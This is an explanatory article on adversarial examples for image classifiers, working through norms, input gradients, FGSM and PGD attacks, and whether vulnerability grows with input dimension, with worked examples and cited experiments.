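# Input dimension and first-order adversarial vulnerability

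## Adversarial perturbations, norms and input gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph. An attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to models behaving linearly on inputs with many values, where tiny changes to each value add up to a large change in the output.

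Experiments have found that classifiers with higher-dimensional inputs are easier to fool. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, attacked a range of networks at each size, and found that adversarial examples were easier to construct for larger images. They leave open whether the cause lies in the data and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or in the way people build networks. "Easier to fool" is also ambiguous, because an attacker can sometimes move a network's output a long way without changing the class it predicts. Evidence about how far the output moves therefore does not settle whether the prediction changes.

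### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier's input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has one number per pixel, so d = 784. A colour image has three per pixel (red, green and blue), so d = 3,072 for the 32-by-32 photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528, which is 49 times the CIFAR-10 value.

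The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If a picture of a cat scores 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the margin is 3. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

Training requires a smoother measure of error than right or wrong, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. It turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With only two classes the loss depends on nothing but the margin m:

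loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.049, and a margin of zero gives 0.693.

The input gradient, g, is a list of d derivatives, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one input value changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes g. An attacker adjusts x to raise the loss and leaves the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

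### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of d changes to add to x. To say that it is small one needs a norm, a rule that turns the list into a single size. For the vector (2, −3, 6) the three common norms give:

- L1, the sum of the absolute values: 2 + 3 + 6 = 11
- L2, the Euclidean length: √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7
- L-infinity, the largest absolute value: 6

The attacker must keep the chosen norm of the perturbation δ at or below a budget, epsilon (ε). Under an L-infinity budget, every input value can change by up to ε, no matter how many others change. Under an L2 budget, the values share the budget, so a large change to one leaves less for the rest. Neither norm models human vision well. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) describe the search for a norm that faithfully reflects human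 perception as a project in its own right.

### The largest first-order rise in loss

For a small enough perturbation the loss behaves almost like a straight line, and its change is the sum of each input change times the matching derivative:

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) ≈ g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as the budget allows. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose the change to each of the d coordinates separately, because each coordinate's limit is independent of the others. The best change to coordinate i has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so it contributes ε|gᵢ|. The resulting δ is the sign perturbation, and the contributions add up to ε times the L1 norm of g.

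An L2 budget limits the overall length of δ to ε, so changing one coordinate more leaves less for the others. The sum g · δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points in the direction of g and has length ε. The rise is then ε times the L2 norm of g.

Both results are cases of one identity. For any norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value that g · u can take when u has size at most 1. Scaling u up to size ε multiplies that value by ε, so

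largest first-order rise in loss = ε × (dual norm of g)

L1 is dual to L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. In general, an Lp budget pairs with the Lq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose the vector above is an input gradient, g = (2, −3, 6), and ε = 0.1. With an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is 0.1 × 11. With an L2 budget, the best perturbation is 0.1 × g/7, or about (0.029, −0.043, 0.086), and the loss rises by 0.7, which is 0.1 × 7.

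The same ε stands for different amounts of change in the two norms, so these two figures do not show that L-infinity attacks are stronger. The sign perturbation here has a Euclidean length of 0.173, and an L2 perturbation of that length could produce a rise of 1.21.

Random noise produces a much smaller rise on average. If a coin toss decides the sign of each 0.1, the average rise over the eight sign patterns is zero, because each pattern has an opposite that cancels it. Only one of the eight patterns reaches 1.1, and with d inputs and no zero derivatives, only one in 2^d reaches the maximum. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues distinguish adversarial noise by the fact that the contributions of its coordinates add up, whereas those of random noise tend to cancel.

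For a fixed L-infinity budget, the first-order effect of input dimension depends on how the L1 norm of g changes as d grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this norm grows with the square root of d in untrained deep networks, under conditions on the random starting weights.

### One step and many steps

An attack using the sign perturbation needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes g at the original image, then adds ε times the sign of each derivative. They demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, and the predicted class changed. For logistic regression, where one linear score determines the probability, no perturbation within the L-infinity budget raises the loss more. For a deep network, it's a guess based on the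 gradient at one point. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, discourage its use because the step works well only if the gradient at x predicts the loss well some distance away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with a series of shorter steps. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker proceeds as follows:

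1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, and any that has left the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss when used as an attack. "Projection" refers to the clipping. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps with a step size α of ε/4 on 28-by-28 greyscale images of clothing, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network that classified 91.6% of clean test images correctly got none of the 10,000 right under attack at ε = 0.1. The failures were concentrated at the first step.

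Because PGD is a search, its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. The best evidence that it seldom misses much comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended in many different places, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. As the researchers acknowledge, this cannot rule out an isolated peak in the loss that gradient steps do not reach.

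### When the loss rises and the class stays the same

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define adversarial vulnerability as the probability, over inputs, that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class, and adversarial damage as the average rise in loss after the attack. If the loss counts errors, damage is the drop in accuracy. This drop is never larger than the vulnerability, and it can be smaller because a switch from one wrong class to another changes the prediction without lowering accuracy.

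Some other definitions of an adversarial example require the new prediction to be wrong for the altered image, and others require it to differ from the original image's true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows.

With cross-entropy, damage can change while vulnerability stays the same. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the worst perturbation within the budget lowers image A's margin from 3 to 1 and image B's from 0.2 to −0.2. A developer can then multiply every score by ten by scaling the last layer's weights and biases.

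| Image | Margin before and after | Loss before and after | Rise in loss | Class changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 → 1 | 0.049 → 0.313 | 0.265 | No |
| B | 0.2 → −0.2 | 0.598 → 0.798 | 0.200 | Yes |
| A, scores × 10 | 30 → 10 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 | No |
| B, scores × 10 | 2 → −2 | 0.127 → 2.127 | 2.000 | Yes |

In the original network, the image that keeps its class has the larger rise in loss. Scaling the weights raises the average damage from 0.23 to 1.00, but the same one of the two images changes class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note this effect of rescaling weights. A large loss gradient therefore does not by itself show that a network is easy to fool.

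Whether a small perturbation can change the predicted class depends on the margin relative to the size of its gradient. To first order, an attacker can lower the margin by ε times the dual norm of the margin's gradient, so the prediction changes once that product exceeds the margin. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both the product and the margin by ten, so the same perturbations change the prediction. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, therefore distinguishes the margin between scores from the input margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that training for a larger gap between scores need not move the decision boundary further from the image.

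### What "first-order" leaves out

A first-order prediction uses the slope at x and ignores curvature, which is how the slope changes along the path. The loss function contributes some curvature even if the scores are perfectly linear in the input. For image A, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.047 at m = 3, so a drop of 2 in the margin should raise the loss by 0.095. The actual rise is 0.265, nearly three times as much.

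The network also adds curvature. An appendix to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on selecting input features, splits the change in loss into g · δ and a remainder. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most some constant K per unit of Euclidean distance, so the remainder is at most half of K times the squared L2 norm of δ. A sign perturbation has an L2 norm of ε√d, so for a fixed ε and K this bound grows in proportion to d. The actual remainder may be much smaller, but a tiny change per pixel does not guarantee a good linear approximation in a large image.

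One can check for curvature in the loss by comparing gradient directions at successive PGD steps. If the loss were linear, the cosine between them would be 1. Early in the attack, Durgule measured an average cosine of 0.76 for a network trained on PGD-perturbed images with ε = 0.1, and 0.20 for one trained with ε = 0.2. The second network was more robust, so a gradient that changes direction between steps does not by itself show that a network is vulnerable.

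Curvature can also make a one-step attack misleading. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that occurs during training on FGSM examples, in which accuracy against FGSM rises sharply, sometimes past accuracy on clean images, while accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero. In one such network, trained at ε = 8/255, FGSM did serious harm at 2/255 but much less at 6/255. If the loss were linear, the larger step would always do more harm. The network had overfitted to perturbations of particular sizes and remained vulnerable to sizes in between.

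The first-order account is still useful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, at small budgets on CIFAR-10, the average gradient norm closely tracked measured vulnerability across networks trained in several ways, even when the attacker used PGD. This is good evidence that the gradient norm accounts for much of those networks' vulnerability at those budgets, though the rescaling example shows that the relation cannot hold for every possible network.

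## Why a sign perturbation moves a linear score by the L1 norm of its weights

With two classes, a linear classifier computes a single score

f(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The derivative of the score with respect to input i is the weight wᵢ, whatever the image, so a first-order prediction of the score is exact. The distance of the score from zero, |f(x)|, plays the role of the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this simple case and then extended it to deep networks.

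### From sensor precision to the L1 norm

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same class to two images that differ by less than that at every pixel, at least when the classes are well separated. This is a reason to use an L-infinity budget, which limits the change to each pixel separately. The limit comes from the file format, so it is the same for images of any size.

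Because the weights are the derivatives of the score, the sign perturbation here is δ = ε sign(w), and the earlier result for an L-infinity budget becomes

change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε × (L1 norm of w)

The 2014 paper omits ε from its formula for δ, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restores it when restating the argument.

Let m now stand for the average absolute value of a weight, rather than the margin. The L1 norm of w is m × d, so the score changes by ε × m × d. If ε and m stay fixed, the change grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs.

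Suppose ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01. The sign perturbation moves the score by 0.03 when d = 784 and by 5.9 when d = 150,528, which is 192 times as far. By changing each pixel by at most 1/255, an attacker could lower a score of 3 only to 2.97 in the small image, but to −2.9 in the large one, which changes the class.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that the smallest per-pixel change that reaches the decision boundary is |f(x)| divided by the L1 norm of w. For a score of 3 and the same average weight, that change is 0.38 of the pixel range when d = 784 and 0.002 when d = 150,528. The latter is about half the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record.

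Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image have much greater amplitude.

### Random noise of the same size

If coin tosses decide the sign of each ε, the changes cancel on average, but any particular set of tosses will move the score somewhat. Input i contributes either +εwᵢ or −εwᵢ, which has a variance of ε²wᵢ². The tosses are independent, so the variances add up to ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²). The square root of this sum gives the typical size of the change:

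typical change from random noise = ε × (L2 norm of w)

Both perturbations change every input by ε, but the sign perturbation moves the score more, by a factor of the L1 norm of w divided by its L2 norm.

The ratio of the L1 norm of w to its L2 norm is at most √d. The L1 norm is the dot product of the vector of absolute weights with a vector of d ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two vectors' Euclidean lengths, which are the L2 norm of w and √d. The ratio equals √d when all the weights have the same magnitude. Its minimum is 1, when only one weight is nonzero. The classifier then uses a single input, and adding more unused inputs does not change the ratio.

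Weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution come close to the upper limit. If they have mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The L1 norm is then about dσ√(2/π) and the L2 norm about σ√d, so the ratio is about √(2d/π), or 0.8√d. Franceschi and colleagues prove the same limit for a weight vector that points in a uniformly random direction. With ε = 1/255, Gaussian weights and an average weight size of 0.01, the changes in the score are:

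| Input dimension d | Sign perturbation | Typical random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.031 | 0.0014 | 22 |
| 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.0027 | 44 |
| 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.019 | 310 |

Random noise is very unlikely to raise the score by close to the maximum. With 784 weights of equal size, if a fair coin toss decides the sign of each input's change, the probability of reaching even half the maximum rise is below 10⁻⁴² by Hoeffding's inequality.

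This also explains why training on noisy images gives little protection against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, on handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training with a random +ε or −ε at each pixel only reduced this to 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε gave 90.4%. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9% in a larger network of the same kind. They reason that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it often makes the image no harder to classify.

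### The gap in trained classifiers

Researchers had noticed the difference between random and adversarial noise before they had a formula for it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full pixel range, made handwritten MNIST digits hardly readable but still left classification accuracy at 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The paper described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. The linear account does not require such pockets, because a random direction has little overlap with w.

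Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, in Euclidean length. They also trained a linear support vector machine to tell 4s from 5s in 784-pixel MNIST images scaled to length 1. The shortest adversarial perturbation had an average length of 0.08, and random noise had to be about 12 times as long, at 0.97, before it changed the prediction 1% of the time. This matches the ratio of √784/2.33, or 12.0, from the linear calculation, since only 1% of draws from a Gaussian distribution lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

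Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so the result does not automatically apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that the √d ratio still holds if the boundary between each pair of nearby classes is flat enough. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace needs one about √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

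They tested this prediction on four trained networks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With k equal to a hundredth of d, the perturbation should be 10 times as long, and the measured averages were 4% to 10% above that. An attacker can therefore give up 99% of the dimensions and still succeed with a fairly small perturbation. The largest factor they tested was 10. For a single random direction on ImageNet, where √d is about 400, the paper shows one example, a picture of a cauliflower that a network labels an artichoke only once the noise is plainly visible.

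Franceschi and colleagues tested fully random noise more systematically, on 200 ImageNet photographs and VGG-19, a deep image classifier. Their formula accurately predicted the network's tolerance of random noise across a range of norms, using a constant fitted to a linear digit classifier without refitting it for the deep network. The formula also predicted that coarse rounding of pixel values should do little harm, and most images kept their label when stored with as few as 3 bits. These rounding errors can be far larger than 1/255, but they are not aligned with the gradient.

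*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses errors on noisy images to predict where adversarial examples lie. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each input. The decision boundary is then 0.23 from the original image, whatever the input dimension d. The noise has a typical length of 0.1√d, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. For the CIFAR-10 image, the nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

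They made the same comparison for trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using PGD to search for the nearest error. For most test images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The largest departure was in an adversarially trained network, where errors were further away than predicted. This is good evidence that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks are flat enough for the linear approximation to be useful. However, PGD can miss closer errors, so the measured distances may overstate the true ones.

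None of this yet shows that larger inputs are more vulnerable. The √d ratio compares two kinds of noise at the same input dimension, and it can grow because random noise becomes less harmful while adversarial noise stays just as effective. In the calculation by Ford and colleagues, the boundary is 0.23 away in both 3 and 3,072 dimensions. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard constructed a family of images in which the adversarial distance is 0.1 at every d, yet at d = 2,500 their linear classifier tolerates random noise of at least 15 times that length. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard call the √d factor a "blessing of dimensionality" because it protects classifiers from random noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, shows that in a linear regression problem the harm from random perturbations vanishes as d grows, while the harm from worst-case perturbations does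 not.

### The premises of the dimension argument

To conclude that deep networks become easier to fool as their inputs grow, one has to add four premises to the L1 formula.

1. The per-pixel budget does not shrink as d grows. Each new input then gives the attacker another change of the full size ε. If the budget instead fixed the Euclidean length of the perturbation at c, the attacker could change every input by only c/√d. With weights of equal and constant size, the score would then move in proportion to √d rather than d.

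2. The average weight size does not shrink as d grows. This keeps the contribution of each input from falling, so that under a fixed per-pixel budget the total grows in proportion to d. If weights shrink like 1/√d, as they do under variance-preserving initialization, the total grows only like √d. If they shrink like 1/d, it does not grow at all.

3. The margin does not grow as fast as the shift that the attacker can cause. Without this premise the score may move a long way and the predicted class stay the same. It is open to the objection that the clean score is also a sum over d inputs and may grow too.

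4. A deep network responds roughly linearly over the whole step. This allows one to replace w with the input gradient and apply the formula to a network that is not linear.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave reasons for both the fixed budget and the linear response. They attributed the linear response to designers deliberately using nearly linear components, such as rectified linear units, because these make networks easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that the response is linear. It found significant non-linearity within small steps, and more along the sign of the gradient than in a random direction. The 2014 paper takes the average weight size as given and does not examine how the margin changes with d.

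### The experiments of 2014

To test the linear account, Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to several kinds of classifier. The clearest test is logistic regression, because the sign perturbation is the best possible attack on it. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST rose from 1.6% to 99%. The other classifiers sorted images into all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They included a shallow softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per class, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points.

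| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence in them. The researchers took this as support for their view that linear behaviour makes the other models confidently wrong. They also tracked a maxout network's ten class scores as they moved one image along the sign direction. The scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the predictions stayed wrong over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small isolated pockets.

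Further support comes from the mistakes of a deep maxout network, which resembled those of a linear model, though not perfectly. Among adversarial examples that both the maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

The budgets in the table are much larger than sensor precision would justify. The MNIST budget, ε = 0.25, is about 64 times the 8-bit step of 1/255. The paper's justification is that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits. For CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values.

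For logistic regression, the budget ε matters a great deal. With 784 inputs and ε = 0.25, the sign perturbation moves the score by 196 times the average weight size, so an average size of 0.026 is enough to overturn a score of 5. At ε = 1/255, the average size would have to be 1.6. The MNIST results show that small changes add up when their signs match those of the weights, but not that changes too small for an image file to record could overturn a score.

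The GoogLeNet example uses a budget of that kind, ε = 0.007 on the network's own input scale. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post that reproduces the example, reports that the network labels the altered picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This is a striking demonstration on a high-dimensional input, but it covers only one image.

None of these experiments varies the input dimension d. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images differ in size, but the datasets also have different classes, and the researchers used different networks and budgets for each, so we cannot attribute any difference between the results to d.

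*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports PGD attacks on a ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs, in which the attacker could change only a random subset of the input values. When the subset was small, adversarial examples were hard to find even with a large ε. This fits the idea that many small contributions add up in a trained deep network. But the classifier always received all 150,528 values, so the experiment varied how many inputs the attacker controlled and did not vary d.

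Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity did vary d in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, using the same task of telling 3s from 7s. They resized the MNIST images to several sizes between 10 by 10 and 36 by 36 pixels and trained a logistic regression model at each size. The average Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary, divided by √d, was almost the same at every size.

That quotient is a lower limit on the per-pixel change an attacker needs, because a perturbation that changes no input by more than ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√d. The limit did not fall even though d rose from 100 to 1,296. It would have fallen about thirteenfold if the score shift had grown in proportion to d while the margin stayed constant.

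## What is held fixed when the input grows

The result from Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity is consistent with the L1 formula, which gives the shift in the score for a particular budget and set of weights. Enlarging an image can change both of these, as well as the clean score that the attacker has to overturn. Whether large inputs look more vulnerable than small ones depends on how all three change with d.

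### Converting a budget between norms and image sizes

Suppose an attacker changes every input value by the same amount, ε_∞, either up or down. The Lp norm of this perturbation is the pth root of a sum of d identical terms, each equal to ε_∞ to the power p. This gives a rule for converting budgets:

ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p)

The L-infinity budget ε_∞ does not depend on the input dimension d. The matching L2 budget is ε_∞√d, and the matching L1 budget is ε_∞d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use these scalings to compare attacks across norms and image sizes.

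Other researchers report the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes, which equals the squared L2 norm divided by d. Its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) change, has the same units as a pixel value. The table converts one perturbation, which changes every value by 1/255, at two image sizes.

| Measure | 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072) | 224 × 224 colour image (d = 150,528) | Ratio |
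|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 1 |
| L2 norm | 0.217 | 1.52 | 7 |
| L1 norm | 12.0 | 590 | 49 |
| MSE | 0.000015 | 0.000015 | 1 |
| RMS change | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 1 |

The RMS change equals the L-infinity norm here only because every value changes by the same amount. Otherwise it is smaller than the norm, since a few pixels can change by much more than the average. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report typical MSEs between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ for successful attacks, which are RMS changes of 0.01 to 0.001, or about 2.5 to 0.25 steps in an 8-bit image.

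Simon-Gabriel and colleagues justify the rule with a signal-to-noise ratio, the L2 norm of the image divided by the L2 norm of the perturbation. Natural images have roughly the same statistics at every resolution, so resizing one leaves its average squared pixel value about the same. The L2 norm of the image therefore grows as √d, and the L2 budget must grow at the same rate to keep the ratio constant. They chose this ratio because it corresponds to a physical ratio of power, which they think the eye responds to. They acknowledge that the eye's sensitivity also depends on how coarse or fine a pattern is, and they use the rule only for orders of magnitude.

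The argument works for L2 and L-infinity budgets. The paper's appendix extends it to L1, where it fails. To first order, the best attack under an L1 budget puts the entire change on the input coordinate with the largest derivative. For d = 784 and ε_∞ = 1/255, the rule would allow a change of 3.1 to a single pixel, about three times the pixel range.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason to let an L2 budget grow with the input dimension d. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the greatest possible L2 distance between two images is √d, so a perturbation of length 1 is a much smaller fraction of that distance for large images than for small ones.

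### Opposite trends from the same attacks

Suppose the smallest sign perturbation that fools a classifier changes each value by 0.010 at 32 by 32 pixels and by 0.004 at 224 by 224. The larger image is then 2.5 times as easy to attack when measured by the change per value, but almost three times as hard when measured by Euclidean length, because the L2 norms of the two perturbations are 0.55 and 1.55.

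If all the derivatives have the same magnitude, the sign perturbation is also the shortest one in L2. The attack then works only on the small image with an L2 budget of 1, and only on the large image with a per-pixel budget of 0.006.

An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows why the choice of measure matters. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They then adversarially trained a network at each size and plotted its errors against the L2 budget. Each doubling of the image's width doubled the L2 length of the perturbations that the network could withstand, so robustness in L2 terms was four times as high at the largest size as at the smallest. But √d also quadruples between those sizes, so the RMS change needed was about the same for all three.

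The choice of measure can also change how a theorem appears to depend on dimension. For images spread over the whole range of pixel values, Shafahi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the share of images that the classifier either gets wrong already or misclassifies after a perturbation within an L2 budget. This bound depends on the input dimension d only through any effect d has on how densely the images of a class cluster. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrote the bound in terms of MSE by replacing the L2 budget with √(d × MSE). For a fixed MSE, the bound approaches 100% as d grows, provided the clustering stays limited. The apparent effect of dimension comes from letting the L2 budget grow with d.

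### How fast the weights shrink

If every weight of a linear classifier has magnitude m, the dual norm of the weights is m × d^(1/q). The conversion rule sets the budget at ε_∞ × d^(1/p). Because 1/p + 1/q = 1, the largest shift in the score is

ε_∞ × d^(1/p) × m × d^(1/q) = ε_∞ × m × d

for every norm. Once the budgets follow the rule, the choice of norm no longer affects the trend. What matters is how m changes as d grows.

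The table starts with an average weight size of 0.01 at d = 3,072 and a per-pixel budget of 1/255. The last column gives the trend for a fixed L2 budget instead.

| Average weight size | Shift at d = 3,072 | Shift at d = 12,288 | Shift at d = 150,528 | Growth of the shift | Growth with a fixed L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.12 | 0.48 | 5.9 | Like d | Like √d |
| Falls as 1/√d | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.84 | Like √d | None |
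| Falls as 1/d | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | None | Shrinks as 1/√d |

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that the average size of the weights stays constant as the input dimension d grows, which makes vulnerability grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect it to grow as √d instead, because a network's initial weights usually shrink as 1/√d.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give an example with weights that fall as 1/√d. They study regression, where the model predicts a number y instead of a class. For a linear model, the attack increases the absolute error by exactly the budget times the dual norm of the weights.

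In one example, each of d features has mean y/√d, where y is the target, and noise of standard deviation 1/√d. The model gives every feature a weight of 1/√d. As d grows, the noise averages out and the mean squared prediction error falls as 1/d. The L2 norm of the weights stays at 1, but their L1 norm is √d.

An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 adds 1 to the error when there are 100 features and 10 when there are 10,000. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.1 adds 0.1 in both cases. As the number of features grows, the model becomes more accurate and more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks, while the error added by L2 attacks stays the same.

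Feature values shrink as the input dimension d grows. If y has a variance of 1, a typical feature value is about 0.14 with 100 features and 0.014 with 10,000. The L-infinity budget of 0.1 is therefore smaller than a typical feature value with 100 features but seven times as large with 10,000. Under the signal-to-noise argument, the budget would fall to 0.01 for 10,000 features, and the attack would again add 1 to the error.

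A fixed L-infinity budget could still be reasonable for these features if, for example, it reflected the precision of an instrument that measures each one separately. Image pixels do not become fainter at higher resolution, so the signal-to-noise argument supports a fixed per-pixel budget for images. The growth in this example therefore does not directly apply to image size.

Ribeiro and Schön found the same difference between norms in a simulation with more features than training examples. Adding features lowered the ordinary error and the error under L2 attack but raised the error under L-infinity attack.

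### The clean score can grow as well

The table of weight sizes shows how far the score moves, but the predicted class changes only if the score crosses zero. Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected to the 2014 argument on these grounds in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the shift w · δ grows in proportion to d, but argue that the clean score w · x does too, so their ratio stays constant as long as the distributions of the weights and pixel values stay the same.

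To illustrate this, they trained two linear support vector machines (SVMs) to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, one on the original 28-by-28 images and the other on versions enlarged to 200 by 200 by linear interpolation, which fills in new pixels from their neighbours. To make the images more varied, they also added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to every pixel of both sets. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%.

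Tanay and Griffin then moved every test digit along the direction of the SVM's weights and recorded how far the digits had to move before the SVM misclassified 99% of them.

| Image size | d | L2 perturbation needed | RMS change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 4.6 | 0.164 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 31 | 0.155 |

The larger images needed a perturbation almost seven times as long, but the change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, falling by about 6%. If the clean score had stayed the same, the change per pixel would have fallen to about 0.003 with a shift that grew in proportion to d, or to 0.023 with one that grew in proportion to √d.

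This is strong evidence against the claim that more pixels are enough to make a linear classifier easier to fool. But it covers only one pair of digits and one enlargement, and the SVMs were strongly regularised, meaning that training heavily penalised large weights. Tanay and Griffin note that less regularisation gives lower error rates, but they also found that too little leads to overfitting and much stronger adversarial examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens to weakly regularised classifiers as images grow.

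### When the objection holds

Even if the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same, w · x may not grow in proportion to d, because it also depends on whether the weights align with the image.

To see this, measure each pixel relative to its average over the dataset, and suppose the bias places the decision boundary at the average image. Let s be the RMS size of these centred pixel values, and let every weight have magnitude m. The centred image has a Euclidean length of s√d and the weight vector has a length of m√d. If θ is the angle between them,

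clean score = m × s × d × cos θ

shift = ε × m × d

shift ÷ clean score = ε ÷ (s × cos θ)

Both m and d cancel, so input dimension affects the ratio only if the alignment, cos θ, changes with d.

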